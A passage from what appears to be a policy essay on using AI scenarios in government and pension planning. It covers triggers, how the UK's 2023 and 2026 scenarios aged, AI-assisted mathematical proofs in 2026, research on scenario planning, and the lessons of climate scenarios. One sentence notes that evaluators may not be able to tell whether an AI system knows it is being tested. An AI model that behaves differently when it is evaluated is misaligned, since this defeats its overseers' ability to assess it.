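The first step should be cheap because the first sign is wrong slightly more often than it is right. Revenue doubles in 30 of the fund's 100 futures, and 16 of those are false alarms. If the fund waits for a second, independent and equally reliable sign, both appear in only 13 futures, and progress accelerates in about three-quarters of those. But the fund then misses about half of the futures in which progress accelerates. A sensible compromise is to take a cheap step after one sign and an expensive one after two. The staged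 retraining programme described earlier could reserve college places at the first sign and fill them at the second.

Some triggers should also end a programme. If graduates of a course earn no more than people who didn't take it, the ministry should stop expanding it, even if AI is advancing as fast as expected. An ordinary recession could set off a trigger based on youth unemployment, so the ministry should compare occupations exposed to AI with others.

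Signposts are harder for pension and sovereign wealth funds to use, because other investors see them too. A rule to sell AI shares when AI revenue disappoints would usually take effect after the price had fallen. Triggers are more useful for decisions that don't require a fund to beat the market, such as how much cash to hold, whether to commit money to another data centre, and how closely its bonds should match the pensions it owes.

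### How the first UK scenarios aged

GO-Science wrote its first scenarios in 2023 but published them only in April 2025. Officials warned that parts of the report might soon become dated, and the lowest capability level has become the most dated. At that level, AI in 2030 would be limited to "call and response", answering requests under human oversight. By February 2026, AI could already complete some software tasks that take people 12 hours.

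The June 2026 edition also treats part of the highest 2023 capability level as a minimum. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, one of the two 2023 scenarios with the top capability score, a company announces a system shortly before 2030 that can work on one task for several days or weeks. In the 2026 edition, even the slowest path has AI completing tasks that would take an experienced person days, at least in fields such as software. The first description measures how long the AI works and the second how long a person would need, but the change is still large for less than three years.

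| 2023 scenario | Capability score | Closest 2026 scenario | Capability score | Other main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | Slow Burn | 1 | Market correction in 2028 instead of 2025 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | Open Frontier | 1 | More economic benefits from open models |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | Transformation Economy | 3 | Adoption raised from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | Take-Off | 5 | Safety lowered from 4 to 1 |
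| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Merged into Take-Off | 5 | Augmented Growth takes its place |

The scale changed between editions, so these scores aren't evidence that officials became less optimistic about AI. Even a score of 1 now represents AI more capable than that of 2026, which already exceeded much of what the 2023 edition described in its middle scenarios. If officials reset the scale with each edition, they should also publish a few fixed measures so that readers can track how expectations change.

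The 2023 report was also wrong about a crash. In its AI Disappoints scenario, delayed products cause an "AI bust" and a brief financial crisis in 2025, which didn't happen. In the 2026 edition's Slow Burn scenario, a correction comes in 2028. That edition lists many differences between the two sets of scenarios but doesn't mention this one. Moving the date may be reasonable, since a crash could still happen, but officials who postpone an event should explain why they still consider it plausible.

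The themes of the 2023 scenarios have lasted better than their levels and dates. The scenarios covered highly capable open models, autonomous agents and evaluators who can't tell whether an AI system knows it is being tested, and officials still have to deal with all of these.

Some users have already dropped the lower scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set by assuming high capability and keeping only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This is defensible because hospitals will have to deal with very capable AI whether or not it improves as fast as some people expect. But all three scenarios score 4 or 5 for adoption. Since the department treats the depth of adoption as uncertain, it should add a scenario in which hospitals barely use the AI they could buy.

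### The June 2026 floor and the new proofs

The lowest capability level in the 2026 edition may be out of date too. At this level, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". Mathematics is a direct test of whether this description still holds. On the slowest path, AI outperforms experts in fields such as software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation, and mathematics is added to these examples only on the middle path.

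The first evidence came in August. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a staff member asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven share of certain numbers that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland as saying this showed that AI was "capable of doing interesting mathematical research", beyond solving problems that people give it.

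Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. The mathematician James Maynard told TechSpot that "there is no pathway" from those approaches to the full hypothesis. He may well have been right, since the proof three months later used a different approach, but a planner who took his remark as a forecast about AI would have been badly wrong.

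People guided the later results to very different degrees:

- **Navier–Stokes, September.** OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down. An internal AI system produced it, and OpenAI also published a version that a computer can check. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). People chose the problem and set up the agents. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.
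- **Riemann, November.** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, combined two ideas in a simpler setting and guided Claude towards the corresponding case in the real problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that AI couldn't have found this proof alone and describes a collaboration lasting months. The community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean verified the result.
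- **Invariant subspaces, December.** An internal Anthropic model found a counterexample that settled a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, and the company's researchers then confirmed it, as *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts.

The Riemann proof is the most famous of these results but the weakest evidence of autonomy. Navier–Stokes and the December counterexample are much stronger evidence. If "autonomously" means finding the decisive argument after people have chosen the question, AI passed the floor in mathematics within three months of the report's publication and more than three years before 2030. Buckmaster's accusation leaves some doubt about the September result but doesn't affect the December one. If the word also requires AI to choose its own questions, the evidence is weaker, and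 Claude's August result comes closest to meeting that definition.

The proofs don't show that the floor is too low in medicine or materials science, where someone has to run experiments. They also don't test another part of the floor, that AI in 2030 can't learn continuously once people are using it. The Government Office for Science should therefore score capability separately for work that a computer can check and work that it can't, and raise the floor for the first kind. That distinction would also help the ministry with the payroll course. Software can check whether the accounts balance, but it can't so easily check whether a manager was right to approve an unusual payment.

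Slow Burn should stay in the scenario set. Its slowdown comes only after 2028, so progress could still stall, though from a higher level than officials assumed. However, nearly three years passed between the two editions, which is too long when a lower bound on AI progress can become outdated in one summer. An annual review would be better, with an extra one whenever AI passes a level that officials had not expected until 2030.

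### Whether scenario planning improves decisions

Keeping scenarios up to date is worth the effort only if people make better decisions with them. Most experiments have tested how people think during a scenario exercise, and the results are mixed.

One of the first things researchers tested was whether scenarios reduce overconfidence. People usually give too narrow a range for an uncertain figure. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker reports experiments in which MBA students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. That is encouraging, but a range can also be too wide. A prediction that unemployment will be between 1% and 50% is likely to be right but wouldn't help a finance ministry.

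Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested whether scenario planning reduces the framing effect, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described as gains or as losses. In their experiment with about 250 management students, it did, and the full planning process also improved decision quality as they measured it. The students worked on a classroom case, so their choices could not be checked against real results.

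Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) studied people closer to the users discussed here. In *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions*, professionals judged freight transport investments before and after using scenarios. Their confidence didn't fall overall, but their opinion of an investment shifted according to how well it did in the scenario they had used. Trustees who see only an AI crash scenario will therefore probably favour bonds too much. Working with several scenarios made the professionals prefer more flexible options, which is more useful because it favours staged programmes. However, the study recorded judgements and not the results of actual investments.

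Scenarios can also make people overestimate how likely a detailed story is. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters to estimate the chances of future events. One group gave a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union an average chance of 0.14%. Another group gave 0.47% to the same break combined with a Soviet invasion of Poland. A combination can't be more likely than one of its parts, but the invasion supplied a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine.

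Philip Tetlock found a related problem among political experts (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). He had specialists work through detailed scenarios for Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, and for Japan. After they split broad outcomes into more specific ones, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. Flexible thinkers, who were otherwise the better forecasters, showed a larger effect, perhaps because they could imagine more ways for each scenario to come true. Planners can reduce this error by estimating the probabilities of broad outcomes before anyone reads the scenarios, and by making the probabilities add up to 100%.

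Evidence from real organisations is weaker. *Does scenario planning affect performance?* (Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis, 2001) compared British water companies and information technology firms. Scenario planning was associated with better results on some measures but not all, and the samples were small. *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018) found that firms well prepared for the future in 2008 were 33% more profitable than average seven years later. But the study measured foresight in general rather than scenario planning, and well-run firms may simply be better at both foresight and making money.

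A convincing study would randomly assign some departments or funds to run scenario exercises and follow their decisions for years. Until somebody does this, the evidence supports using scenarios to find weaknesses and flexible options, but gives little reason to trust probabilities drawn from them.

### What went wrong with climate scenarios

Pension funds have already used scenarios that underestimate a new risk. Large British schemes have had to analyse climate scenarios since 2021, and many reported surprisingly small losses even in a much hotter world. In *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (2023), the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and researchers at the University of Exeter called such results implausible. Some models showed economic gains in a much hotter world, while others showed GDP falling by 65%.

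The small losses came partly from the formula that turned temperature into money. In the 2016 version of DICE, an influential model by the economist William Nordhaus, the loss is roughly:

**share of world output lost = 0.236% × (degrees of warming)²**

Under the damage formula, three degrees of warming reduces output by about 2.1%, and six degrees reduces it by about 8.5%. At growth of 2% a year, the economy would make up the larger loss in about four and a half years. Such a small loss is very hard to believe, because six degrees of warming would completely change the planet. Economists estimated the formula from studies of much smaller changes, and it contains no threshold beyond which ice sheets collapse or millions of people have to move.

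Modellers had some good replies. Nordhaus had added 25% to the damages he could measure to allow for those he couldn't. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors whose scenarios many funds use, had warned that its models left out important risks. In 2024 it adopted a much higher damage estimate, which put losses at about 15% of world GDP by 2050 under current policies.

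However, the study behind that estimate contained errors, including faulty economic data for Uzbekistan, and *Nature* retracted it in December 2025. The study's corrected figure for mid-century was only a little lower, but much more uncertain. The critics were right about what the first models omitted, but this didn't make every larger estimate reliable.

The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of scenario. Accounting for Sustainability's *Using scenario analysis for future resilience* reports that Norges Bank Investment Management estimated a loss of 8% to 10% on American shares if climate policies stay as they are, and 12% in a disorderly scenario with much higher temperatures. When the managers instead wrote a story about extreme weather and worked out how markets would react, they estimated a fall of 24% in shares and 20% in the whole fund. The first method estimates lasting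 damage, while the second estimates a sudden fall in prices, which can exceed the value of that damage. A fund that published only the first set of estimates would mislead its members about how much money they could lose.

People planning for AI could easily repeat the mistake. The task-based formula for productivity works well for small gains, and a modeller who estimates AI's effects from past software could conclude that replacing most office workers would barely change GDP. If a scenario describes dramatic change but its estimated effects are small, the modeller should explain why.

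Two other funds took a broader approach. USS, the largest private pension fund in Britain, wrote four scenarios running to 2030 and used a model that allowed for abrupt changes. Inflation persisted in all four, so the fund bought more inflation-linked bonds and private assets. The Dutch pension investor APG has senior staff develop its scenarios before anyone models them, which exposes assumptions that a model might hide. The USS exercise is better evidence that this approach is useful, because it changed what the fund owned.

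Accounting for Sustainability advises trustees to concentrate on horizons of up to five years and to set aside board time for scenarios, ideally every year. That horizon suits decisions about cash and asset allocation. For AI, a fund should add at least one longer scenario, because AI could change wages and lifespans, which affect the pensions the fund will owe for decades.

### A checklist for outsiders

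A member of parliament, journalist or pension saver can learn a good deal about an AI scenario exercise by asking these questions:

1. Which decision were the scenarios supposed to inform, and did it change?
2. Is AI in the weakest scenario at least as capable as AI is today?
3. Does any scenario combine very capable AI with low adoption, or fast growth with losses for the people or fund concerned?
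4. Can an outsider see the size of each assumed shock and repeat the calculation?
5. Are the losses in the numbers as severe as the events in the story?
6. If the planners give probabilities, did they estimate them before writing the detailed stories?
7. Who watches the signposts, and what will that person do when one reaches its trigger?
8. When is the next revision due, and what do the planners admit they got wrong last time?
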